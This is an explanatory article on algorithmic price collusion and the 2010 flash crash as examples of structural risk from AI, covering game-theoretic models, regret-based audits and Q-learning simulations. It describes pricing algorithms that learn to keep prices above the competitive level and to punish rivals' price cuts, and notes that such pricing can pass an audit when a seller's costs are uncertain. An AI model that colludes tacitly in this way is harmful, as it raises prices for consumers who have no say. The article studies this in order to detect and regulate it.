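# Algorithmic price collusion and flash crashes as evidence of structural risk from AI

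## What it means for automated agents to shift an equilibrium

Algorithmic price collusion happens when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without being told to and without any agreement between the firms that run them. Software already sets many prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) cite a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Older programs follow rules written by people. Newer ones use reinforcement learning, trying out prices and repeating the profitable ones. Calvano and colleagues found that simple reinforcement learning programs learn to charge high prices in simulated markets.

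A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one hit American markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that the main share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. A mutual fund company had started an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, other firms' programs bought and resold them, and buyers became scarce. According to the report, most of the programs did what their owners had set them to do.

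Writers on AI safety and governance cite algorithmic price collusion and flash crashes as observed cases of structural risk. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the incentives or environment of many actors, so that correcting any one of them would leave the risk largely in place. Most of the structural risks that people fear from AI, such as better surveillance making a nuclear crisis harder to contain, have not happened and may never happen. Market activity is recorded, and economists have good theories of markets, so these two cases offer a rare chance to check the idea against events. Judging whether they fit it requires some definitions.

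### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea entered the debate about AI through a short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that analysts usually sorted the dangers into misuse, where people use a system unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. A faked video in a political campaign counts as misuse, while a collision caused by a self-driving car misreading the road counts as an accident. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies for that step, such as punishing the culprit or hiring a more careful engineer.

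Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the chain of causes is often much longer. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading of its origins, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute this, as the article acknowledges. If this reading is right, the trains did great harm even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

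Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the structural view of risk from the misuse and accident views by how much difference a single agent could make. In cases of misuse or accident, one person could have considerably reduced the chance of harm by behaving differently. The structural view starts from situations where the level of risk would stay basically the same if one agent changed its behaviour. They compare this to an avalanche, where knowing why the slope became so steep may be more useful than knowing what set the snow moving.

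The article also distinguishes two directions of influence. AI can change a structure. For example, if better data processing lets one state find another's hidden missiles, even a defensive government has a reason to strike early in a crisis. Existing structures also affect how people build and use AI. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Uber's chief executive was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit at the time. The article doesn't discuss algorithmic pricing or flash crashes. Its nearest economic example is a market that becomes monopolistic because AI favours large companies, which is a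 different mechanism from rivals keeping their prices up.

Later writers disagree about how firm a category structural risk is. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so asking what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense. Its author later went further in the comments, writing that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that sorting risks by which of these "mostly" applies adds confusion. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) keeps the category and divides it into structural causes, causes within the AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also discusses feedback, under the heading "destabilising dynamics", which covers systems that adapt in response to one another.

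Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, how far it pursues what its developer intended) or one system's safety controls. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, and they leave structural risks outside the paper's scope, partly because these often call for new norms or institutions that no developer can supply.

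The 2025 test resembles the 2019 one, but the two can give different answers. Shah and colleagues ask whether one change would have prevented a harm, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether it would have altered the level of risk. If the mutual fund company had sold its contracts more slowly on 6 May 2010, there might well have been no crash that afternoon, so the crash is a doubtful case of structural risk under the 2025 wording. But another large seller could still have met the same market conditions a month later, which is a reason to call the risk structural under the 2019 wording. The 2019 test suits such events better because a single crash nearly always has a trigger that somebody could have avoided.

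### A market with two sellers

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing its own strategy alone. A small market shows what this means for prices. Two firms sell competing products that each cost 1 per unit to make. In every round both choose a price at the same moment, and each potential buyer takes one unit from one of the firms or buys nothing. Calvano and colleagues use a standard formula, logit demand, for how the buyers divide. The share who buy from firm 1 is

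q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing (the outside option), and μ is the differentiation, or how unlike the two products seem to buyers. When μ is close to zero the products are interchangeable and the slightest undercut takes the whole market. In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues the quality is 2, the outside option 0 and the differentiation 0.25, so a lower price wins many of the rival's customers and leaves it some. Firm 1's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − 1) × q₁, per potential buyer.

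A firm that raises its price earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales. Its profit peaks where the margin p₁ − 1 equals μ/(1 − q₁). Both firms are at their peak when both charge about 1.47, and each then sells to 47% of potential buyers and earns 0.223. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) gives a price of 1.4729 for the same market. This is the competitive price, also called the Bertrand-Nash price because it is the Nash equilibrium of a single round of price competition. It is well above the cost of 1 because the products differ, so firms still make a profit when they charge it. Any price above it is supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

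The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both firms would choose. That owner keeps customers who switch between the two products and loses only those who stop buying. The margin therefore equals μ divided by the share who buy nothing, giving a price of about 1.93 (1.9250 in Banerjee) and a profit of 0.337 per firm. Only the outside option limits this price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that in a market of the same type without an outside option, the best joint price has no upper limit. With the numbers used here, removing the outside option would raise the competitive price only from 1.47 to 1.50.

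The monopoly price of 1.93 is not an equilibrium of a single round. If its rival charges that price, a firm does best to charge about 1.66, which raises its profit for the round from 0.337 to 0.41 and cuts the rival's to 0.20. In the table below, surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases minus what they pay. With logit demand, it equals μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the formula above.

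| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Both firms | Consumers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 0.612 | 0.457 | 1.069 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 |

Suppose the firms could charge only 1.47 or 1.93. If the rival charges 1.93, the lower price earns 0.37 and the higher one 0.34. If the rival charges 1.47, the lower price earns 0.22 and the higher one 0.12. The lower price earns more in either case, so both firms choose it and earn 0.22 each, when they could have earned 0.34 each by both charging 1.93. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Learned Collusion* (2023) notes that pricing games with only two prices typically have this structure.

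Real sellers compete repeatedly. If each firm expects the other to answer a price cut with cuts of its own, it must weigh the extra 0.07 from undercutting in one round against a loss of about 0.11 in every later round at the competitive price. A patient firm may then leave its price alone, so high prices can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Economists call this tacit collusion when the expectation of punishment keeps prices up without any agreement.

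The same two firms, with the same costs and customers, can therefore settle on more than one stable price. An AI-shifted equilibrium is a stable outcome among interacting actors that differs from the earlier one because automated systems now make some of the decisions. Suppose the firms charged 1.47 when people set the prices and 1.93 after both installed pricing software. This would be an AI-shifted equilibrium if the new price was stable and the software caused the change. Few real or simulated markets sit exactly at the competitive or monopoly benchmark, so Calvano and colleagues measure how far a market is from the competitive benchmark by its profit gain, which is the extra profit above the competitive level as a share of the extra profit a monopoly would make. A firm that earned 0.28 in this market would have a profit gain of one half.

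The price increase from 1.47 to 1.93 costs consumers about 0.39 and brings the two firms about 0.23 between them. The remaining 0.16 is the value lost from purchases that no longer take place, as the share of people who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%. An outcome is Pareto-inferior if another feasible one would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The higher price does not meet that definition, because returning to the competitive price would cost the firms money. Consumers could in principle pay the firms between 0.23 and 0.39 to return to it, which would leave both sides better off, but nobody organises such payments among many scattered buyers. For the two firms alone, the competitive outcome is the Pareto-inferior one, and competition law is meant to keep them there.

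High prices differ from the dangers that Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly had in mind. They end hopefully, arguing that structural risks are collective, so even rivals gain by working together against them, as states did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. But two sellers who both charge 1.93 have no common interest in going back to 1.47. Consumers need protection from cooperation between the sellers, so any remedy has to come from outside the pair.

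The example also complicates the one-agent test. If either firm charged 1.47 from now on, whatever its rival did, the rival's best reply would also be 1.47, and the price would return to the competitive level. In a market with two sellers, then, changing one agent's behaviour does remove the harm. The harm can still be called structural because neither firm has a reason to make the change, and sellers in every other market where such software is used face similar incentives, so reforming one firm would not help customers in those markets. This argument depends on how widely the software is used and how often it raises prices, and neither can be established by studying a single market.

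### Four questions for each case

A case may only partly fit the description of a shifted equilibrium, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each one. Was anyone at fault? Did automation lead to a different outcome than human decision-makers would have produced? Is the outcome an equilibrium or a temporary disturbance? Who is worse off, the participants or outsiders?

One comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a scale of fault from the law, which runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. A firm that buys pricing software to save staff time is near the innocent end. A firm that buys the same software hoping it will soften competition is closer to intent, even if the programs behave identically. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton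 (2010) wrote of the flash crash that "there was no one culprit", but he also described the markets going into shock when one institution used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts. These remarks are compatible because the firm that triggers a crash need not be to blame for it. However, the seller had picked a program that took no account of price or time, and if that was careless, the crash was partly an ordinary accident.

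The effect of pricing software should be measured against what people would have charged in the same market. People also collude tacitly, so a high price in a market with pricing software is not necessarily due to the software. If human managers in the two-firm market had already settled at 1.80, a rise to 1.93 would be a much smaller shift than the gap between 1.93 and the competitive price. Simulations alone cannot show what people would have charged.

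The sale on 6 May, the day of the crash, can be roughly compared with one that the same fund company had made in the previous twelve months, which was at least as large, according to the executive summary of the CFTC and SEC report. The earlier sale combined manual orders with several algorithms that took price, time and volume into account, and its first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. This supports the view that how the contracts were sold mattered. It is weaker evidence about automation itself, because the earlier sale also used algorithms and the market was already under stress when selling began on 6 May.

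The two cases differ most in stability. Prices that two programs hold for thousands of rounds look like an equilibrium, but one must still check that neither program could do better by changing its own strategy, since a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. The crash was plainly a disturbance as far as prices go. Summarizing their research in LSE Business Review, the economists Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues say it lasted about thirty minutes, after which prices were back at their earlier level.

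The crash may still have arisen from an equilibrium. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes a theoretical model by Huang and Wang in which staying in the market all day is costly for the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, so they choose to carry too little risk to absorb a very large sale. When one arrives, the price has to drop a long way before anyone will take the other side. Each trader is acting sensibly given what the others do, and the stable outcome is a market that works well on most days and crashes now and then. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and end the day with almost none, did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This is consistent with a market in its usual state facing an unusually large sale. But the crash would count as an equilibrium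 shifted by AI only if automation had also made such days more frequent or more severe than they were when people did the trading, and the model does not include that premise.

High prices hurt consumers, who have no part in setting them, and benefit the firms whose software does. The harm in the crash did not divide as clearly between outsiders and participants. Between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges later agreed to cancel them. Many of these trades began as orders from retail customers, who were participants in the market but had no hand in the programs whose interaction had driven the buyers away.

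## Theory: how software can raise prices without an agreement

Economists and computer scientists have described at least three ways pricing software can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms. The programs may punish each other's price cuts. One firm's program may reprice faster than its rival's, which gives the rival less reason to cut prices. Or one program may learn from past prices while the rival uses whichever policy earns the most against it, which keeps prices high even though neither firm punishes price cuts. A rule that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

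### Punishment and patience

Suppose the two firms from the earlier example each follow a grim trigger rule, charging the monopoly price of 1.93 until the other firm charges less, and the competitive price of 1.47 forever after. A firm that undercuts earns 0.4117 in that round instead of 0.3375, and then 0.2229 in every later round.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Staying at 1.93 is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

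δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

The numerator is the gain from one round of undercutting, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later round. Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 40%. The threat is credible because 1.47 is the equilibrium price of a single round, so neither firm could gain by charging anything else once the punishment has begun. The punishment need not be permanent, since one round at 1.47 followed by a return to 1.93 is enough to deter a firm whose δ is at least 0.65.

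At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ would fall to the 0.39 threshold only if each firm took nearly ten years to notice a price cut and respond. So impatience rarely prevents tacit collusion between two sellers. It is harder for them to notice a rival's cut, tell it apart from a dip in demand, and settle on the same high price without talking. Software can help them notice cuts. Calvano and colleagues assume that each firm sees all past prices, and they point out that sellers on Amazon can retrieve these prices with a simple query. The argument also assumes that nobody knows when the market will end. If the firms knew which round was last, both would charge 1.47 in it, because no later round would remain in which to punish a cut. Expecting that, they would also charge 1.47 in the round before, and so on back to the first.

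Other prices pass the same test. If both firms charge 1.70, they need a δ of only 0.17. General results called folk theorems show that any pair of prices giving each seller at least its competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if the sellers are patient enough. For two firms with a δ above 0.39, the theory allows every common price from 1.47 to 1.93, as well as many unequal pairs, and it does not predict which the firms will reach. It applies to people as well as programs, so it gives no reason to think that software would reach a higher price than people would.

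The economist Bruno Salcedo argued in 2015 that optimised pricing algorithms will inevitably reach a collusive outcome. His argument assumes that each algorithm can from time to time observe and "decode" the others while they stay unchanged. A rival that can read a program that will not change for a while can see in advance how it will respond to a higher price, so the program works much like a public promise. Calvano and colleagues call the result's practical relevance controversial and note that firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works.

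### Speed and commitment

Software can commit a firm to a course of action even if nobody can read the code. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) starts from two facts about pricing programs. They set prices by a fixed formula until people rewrite them, and some firms' programs run more often than others'.

The simplest version of their model has two firms with no production costs. Each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. A firm earns the most by charging half the sum of 1 and its rival's price, so if both set prices at the same time, both charge 1 and earn 1. Now suppose firm 1 sets its price once a week, while firm 2 can change its price at any time. Firm 2 still charges its most profitable price, and firm 1 knows this. If firm 1 cuts its price by 0.10, firm 2 soon cuts by 0.05, and firm 1 gains only half as many extra customers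 as it would if firm 2 didn't respond. This makes price cuts less attractive, so firm 1 does best to charge 1.50, and firm 2 replies with 1.25. Firm 1 now earns 1.13 and firm 2 earns 1.56.

Firm 2 never gives up any profit to discipline firm 1. Brown and MacKay also restrict the firms to strategies that ignore the history of prices, which rules out the grim trigger and similar strategies. The supracompetitive prices do not come from tacit collusion.

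The outcome is also stable because each firm wants its speed to differ from its rival's. If both reprice equally often and neither has committed to a formula, prices go back to 1. In a milder example from Brown and MacKay, the fast firm has its advantage for only half of the selling period. The slow firm then charges 1.20 and earns 1.08, while the fast firm charges 1.10 and earns 1.21. One of two slow firms would therefore pay up to 21% of its profit for faster software, and one of two fast firms would pay up to 8% to become slow again. If plain automated repricing counts as AI, this is close to a textbook case of an AI-shifted equilibrium.

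Prices can rise further when both firms commit to formulas. Suppose each program charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both then charge 1.50, the price a single owner of both firms would choose, and neither can gain by switching to another price. If one firm cuts its price by 0.30, the other cuts by only 0.10, which hardly looks like punishment. However, Brown and MacKay prove that formulas of this type can support almost any pair of prices, including low ones, so the model, like the folk theorem, doesn't predict which prices will result. They expect high prices because a formula that follows the rival's price upwards softens competition, and because firms that adjusted their formulas by trial and error in a simple simulation tended to reach higher prices. Not every pair of formulas is an equilibrium, and they cite the example of two Amazon sellers of the same book. One charged 0.9983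 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full cycle raised the prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

Brown and MacKay also recorded hourly prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019, and reported the results without saying which retailer was which. Two of the five could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for identical products, and the weekly retailers charged 28% and 33% more.

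This pattern fits the model, in which the faster firm charges less. Slower retailers could also charge more because they have higher costs or more loyal customers. Brown and MacKay tested for differences in shipping costs and found that these were not the main cause. They then fitted a model of demand to the data and estimated that average prices were 5.2% higher than if all five retailers had set prices simultaneously, with profits 9.6% higher and consumer surplus 4.1% lower. These estimates come from a model that assumes equal costs and uses Google searches as a proxy for sales. Unlike researchers studying German petrol stations, Brown and MacKay did not observe a retailer before and after it bought faster software.

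Speed can also make collusion harder. If firms already earn more when they compete, losing the collusive price hurts them less. In the worked duopoly, if each firm earned 0.28 per round instead of 0.22 after collusion broke down, the patience threshold would rise from 0.39 to 0.56. Brown and MacKay conclude more generally that algorithms may make collusion less likely while raising competitive prices.

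### High prices without threats

Many economists hold that when similar firms charge prices above the competitive level, the cause is either a scheme of rewards and punishments or a failure to optimise. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues constructed a case in which such prices arise without either.

Their argument uses the idea of regret. A seller's regret is how much less it has earned over all the rounds so far than it would have earned by charging the best single price every time, taking its rival's prices as given. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero however the rival behaves. One common design draws each price at random and gradually shifts the odds towards the prices that would have earned the most. No part of it is meant to punish a rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that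 if both sellers use common algorithms of this kind, prices fall to the competitive level, at least when the products are identical.

The result changes when only one seller learns in this way. In the basic market, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Buyers will pay up to 1 and always choose the cheaper seller. The competitive price is close to zero and the monopoly price is 1. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, then picks a pricing policy that earns a good profit against the learner.

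Suppose the optimiser picks each price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it sells whenever the optimiser's price is higher, which happens in a share 1 − p of the rounds, so it earns p × (1 − p) per round on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, where the learner settles and earns 0.25 per round. The optimiser sells whenever its price is below 0.5 and earns 0.125 per round on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, even though one seller sets its prices at random and the other only maximises its own earnings.

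A different lottery does much better. The optimiser can set the odds so that, for any p between 0.37 and 1, its price is above p with probability 0.37/p. The learner then expects to earn 0.37 from every price in that range, so a tiny adjustment to the odds is enough to make it favour the highest prices. It ends up charging just under 1 and sells in the 37% of rounds when the optimiser's price is higher. The optimiser sells in the other 63%, at an average price of about 0.58. Each seller earns 0.37 per round and buyers pay 0.74 on average, about three quarters of the monopoly price.

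Arunachaleswaran and colleagues confirmed the figure of 0.74 by computation for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They proved a weaker result, that both sellers earn at least a small fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue if the optimiser does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. They also showed that the owners may have no reason to switch programs. If the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, which also rules out gains from replacing any one price with another every time the learner used it, then the learner and the best lottery form an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

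The optimiser doesn't undercut the learner in every round because the learner would gradually lower its own prices in response. This threat differs from punishment. The learner would lower its prices only because doing so would then earn it more, whereas a firm that punishes a rival usually gives up profit for a time. The optimiser is in the position of Brown and MacKay's slow retailer, which keeps its price up because it knows that the rival will respond in its own interest.

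One limitation of the model is that it fixes the total quantity buyers purchase, so high prices drive nobody away. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the result to logit demand when buyers are sensitive enough to price, but buyers still cannot choose to buy nothing. The model also assumes that the learner sees all of its rival's prices, including those that lost it the sale.

### An audit based on regret

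Courts in the United States generally require evidence of an express agreement to find firms liable for collusion, and programs that keep prices high on their own leave no such evidence. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, suggest that regulators test the data a pricing program records while it runs, instead of looking for an agreement or reading the program's code.

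Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as non-collusive if it responds to its market with prices close to the best available. Their test estimates the seller's swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor estimates what the seller would have earned by charging something else on those occasions. This requires a record of the price in each round, the quantity sold, and the program's probability of choosing each price. In the original version, the program must also try every price occasionally, because sales at an untried price cannot be estimated. Hartline and colleagues show how to modify any good algorithm to do this with a small loss of profit.

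Calibrated regret is used instead of ordinary regret because it can detect high prices that ordinary regret misses. In one example, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in equilibrium, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who will not pay much, so it offers them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found that ordinary regret can miss high prices even when neither seller has private information. They also dropped the requirement that a program try every price.

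The auditor usually does not know a seller's costs, which creates a loophole. In the worked duopoly, a firm with a cost of 1 that charges 1.93 is far from its best reply, but that price would look competitive to an auditor who thought the cost might be as high as 1.53. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action. Programs that had reached supracompetitive prices failed the audit when the auditor considered a narrow range of possible costs and passed when the range was wide enough. The researchers conclude that regulators would also have to investigate which costs are reasonable in the market.

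If every seller in a market passes the test, prices must end up competitive. The no-threat result shows that much less is guaranteed when only one seller passes. A learner with no swap regret passes by design, but buyers facing it may still pay 0.74 when competition would have brought the price near zero. The optimiser would fail the test, because the learner almost always charges just under 1 and the optimiser could have won nearly every sale by charging slightly less than that. An audit would therefore have to cover all the sellers, including any that set prices without a learning algorithm.

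It would also forbid what looks like ordinary business sense. The optimiser chose the most profitable program available to it, and it fails because that choice accounted for how its rival would respond over time. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this consequence and class algorithms that plan around their rivals' reactions as problematic. In a 1988 case they cite, Judge Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' probable reactions when setting prices. They reply, in effect, that a regulator can impose this requirement on software, because programs that comply already exist and do not earn much less.

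Brown and MacKay's two retailers would probably both pass the audit, although both charge more than the competitive price. The fast retailer always charges its best reply to the slow retailer's price, so it has no regret. If the auditor measures the slow retailer's sales over a whole week, those sales already include the effect of the fast retailer's response, so 1.50 looks like the best price the slow retailer could have charged.

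### Better forecasts and the temptation to cut prices

Software may also help keep prices down. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), in *Collusion by Algorithm*, model firms whose programs forecast demand. Better forecasts let colluding firms fit their prices to demand more closely, which raises their profits. But each firm can also better predict periods of high demand, when undercutting the others would be most profitable. Miklós-Thal and Tucker conclude that better forecasting can lower prices and benefit consumers.

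Suppose that in the duopoly example, half the rounds, chosen at random, bring 1.5 times the usual number of buyers and the other half bring 0.5 times. If the firms cannot predict which kind of round is coming, the threshold δ for keeping the price at 1.93 stays at 0.39. If they can predict the current round perfectly, the gain from undercutting in a busy round is 50% larger while the later punishment is the same on average, and the threshold rises to 0.49. Firms with a δ between 0.39 and 0.49 could then no longer keep the price at 1.93 in busy rounds. Two firms that reprice every day have a δ close to 1 and would not be affected. Forecasting should therefore matter most where collusion is already fragile, for example where many firms compete or price cuts are hard to detect.

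### What the models leave to experiment

These proofs start from programs with known properties. They do not establish whether a program that starts with no knowledge of the market would learn to punish rivals, or would reach high prices only through errors in its learning. They also do not show which programs firms use. Most simulations of algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that this method is particularly common in real pricing.

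Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy. But when two programs learn at the same time, they keep changing each other's environment, and no general result guarantees that they will converge, let alone to a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues thought analytical results were out of reach, so they ran the programs against each other and then checked whether either could have done better.

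## Simulations in which pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

The programs in that experiment start with no information about costs, customers or competition. Each one keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds the current estimate of the value of charging that price in that situation, counting profit from that round and all later ones. Unless the program is experimenting, it charges the price with the highest value in the row for the current situation.

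Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. They chose it because it is popular among computer scientists and because a few parameters with clear economic meaning describe it completely. It also shares its basic design with the programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess.

### How the table changes

After each round the program corrects a single cell, the one for the situation s it was in and the price a it charged:

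new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, and s′ is the situation that the round led to. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the row for s′, which is the program's current estimate of what it will earn from then on if it chooses well. The discount factor δ is 0.95 in the baseline. The whole bracket is a new estimate of what the price was worth, and the learning rate α sets how far the cell moves towards it. With α at 0.15, the updated value is 85% old estimate and 15% new estimate.

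Suppose both firms charged 1.78 in the last round, and one program's table values a cut to 1.58 at 6.30. The program tries the cut while its rival stays at 1.78, and earns 0.35 instead of the 0.32 it would have earned by staying. But low profits have followed such cuts before, so the best value in the table for the new pair of prices is only 6.00. The new estimate of the cut's value is 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.05, and the table entry falls to 0.85 × 6.30 + 0.15 × 6.05 = 6.26. Charging 1.78 forever alongside a rival that does the same is worth about 6.4. After enough rounds like this, the table favours the high price, though nobody has told the program that it has a rival.

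Calvano and colleagues placed two such programs in the logit market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. The programs could choose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. They remembered only the previous round, so a situation was the pair of prices the two firms had just charged. There were 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, which makes 3,375 cells. At the start, each cell held the profit that its price would bring against a rival pricing at random.

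A program can't learn the value of a price without trying it, so it has to experiment. In round t each program picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where β sets how quickly experimentation declines. With β at 0.000004, the programs choose at random in 67% of rounds after 100,000 rounds, in 14% after 500,000 and in 2% after a million. Through these random choices alone, a program visits each cell about 20 times on average. Learning is slow because each round updates only one cell.

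The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations of 100 values of α and 100 values of β. They treated a session as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. They stopped any session that reached a billion rounds without meeting this condition.

### What the programs settled on

Nearly all sessions settled, after an average of 850,000 rounds at the middle of the grid of settings. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the grid, which would correspond to prices of about 1.70 to 1.80 if both firms charged the same price.

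Calvano and colleagues then examined one representative setting, with α at 0.15 and β at 0.000004, where the average profit gain was 85%. The programs were identical at the start, but how each pair coordinated depended on chance events in its own history. In 28% of the sessions, both programs settled on the same constant price. In another 37%, each kept a constant price, but the two prices differed. In the remaining sessions, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually two rounds long.

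To find out whether these outcomes were equilibria, the researchers froze one program's final strategy and calculated the best reply to it. In about half of the sessions at the representative setting, both programs were playing their best replies, which is a Nash equilibrium. In the others the programs came close, and often fell short because the ideal price lay between two of the 15 available prices. Across all sessions, imperfect play reduced profits by an average of 0.2% of what the programs could have earned. Most sessions with cycles of three or more rounds were not equilibria, and their profit gain was lower, at 79%.

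This is good evidence that the high prices can be stable once learning is over. But the test compares strategies against a rival that has stopped learning. It does not show whether a firm would earn more by installing a different kind of program, or by exploiting its rival during the long period of experimentation. Calvano and colleagues list both as questions for later research.

### Forcing one program to cut its price

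Calvano and colleagues tested whether undercutting is profitable once the rival has responded. After the programs had settled, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow the strategies they had learned.

In the sessions where both programs had settled on 1.78, when the override cuts one program's price to 1.58, the other program cuts its own price in the next round by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first program could return to 1.78 in that round, but it charges about 1.55, as if it expected the other's cut. Prices then rise gradually, and in most cases they return to their old level after five to seven rounds.

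The program gains about 0.03 in the round in which it undercuts, but it loses more than twice that in the next round, when both prices are near 1.54 and it earns 0.25 instead of 0.32. Several more poor rounds follow. On average, the forced cut reduced the program's discounted profits by 3–4%. More than 95% of the price cuts that the researchers tried were unprofitable.

The learned punishment is milder than the textbook grim trigger, in which one price cut ends cooperation for good. The grim trigger never appeared in these sessions. Prices stay above 1.47 even in the worst round, and the programs always move back toward their usual prices. Calvano and colleagues explain this by the experimenting during learning. Sooner or later one program tries a low price by chance, and a pair using a grim trigger would then be stuck at low prices until both happened to try higher ones. Pairs that can recover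 do better. In 92% of the sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible situations.

### Why the researchers inferred collusion

High prices alone do not show that algorithms have learned to collude. *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) simulated firms that choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. The Q-learning firms generally restricted output, though seldom as far as a monopoly would, and they did so even when they had no way to punish one another. Waltman and Kaymak considered this a merit, since few learning models could explain collusion under such conditions. Calvano and colleagues thought it more likely that the programs had not learned to play well, because those that could not remember or did not value the future restricted output even more than others did.

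Calvano and colleagues ran the same checks on their own programs. Programs without memory can't detect a rival's price cut and so can't punish it, and they priced almost competitively. The profit gain also shrank as the programs put less weight on future profits, from over 80% to 16% when the discount factor δ was 0.35, below the threshold of about 0.39 needed for the grim trigger to work. The 16% overstates the effect, because the competitive price was not among the 15 available and two programs charging the next price above it would already show a gain of 12%.

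The response to small price cuts is the other main piece of evidence. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. This pattern fits punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their usual level would not be expected to fall further first. Across the grid of settings, harsher punishments were also associated with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

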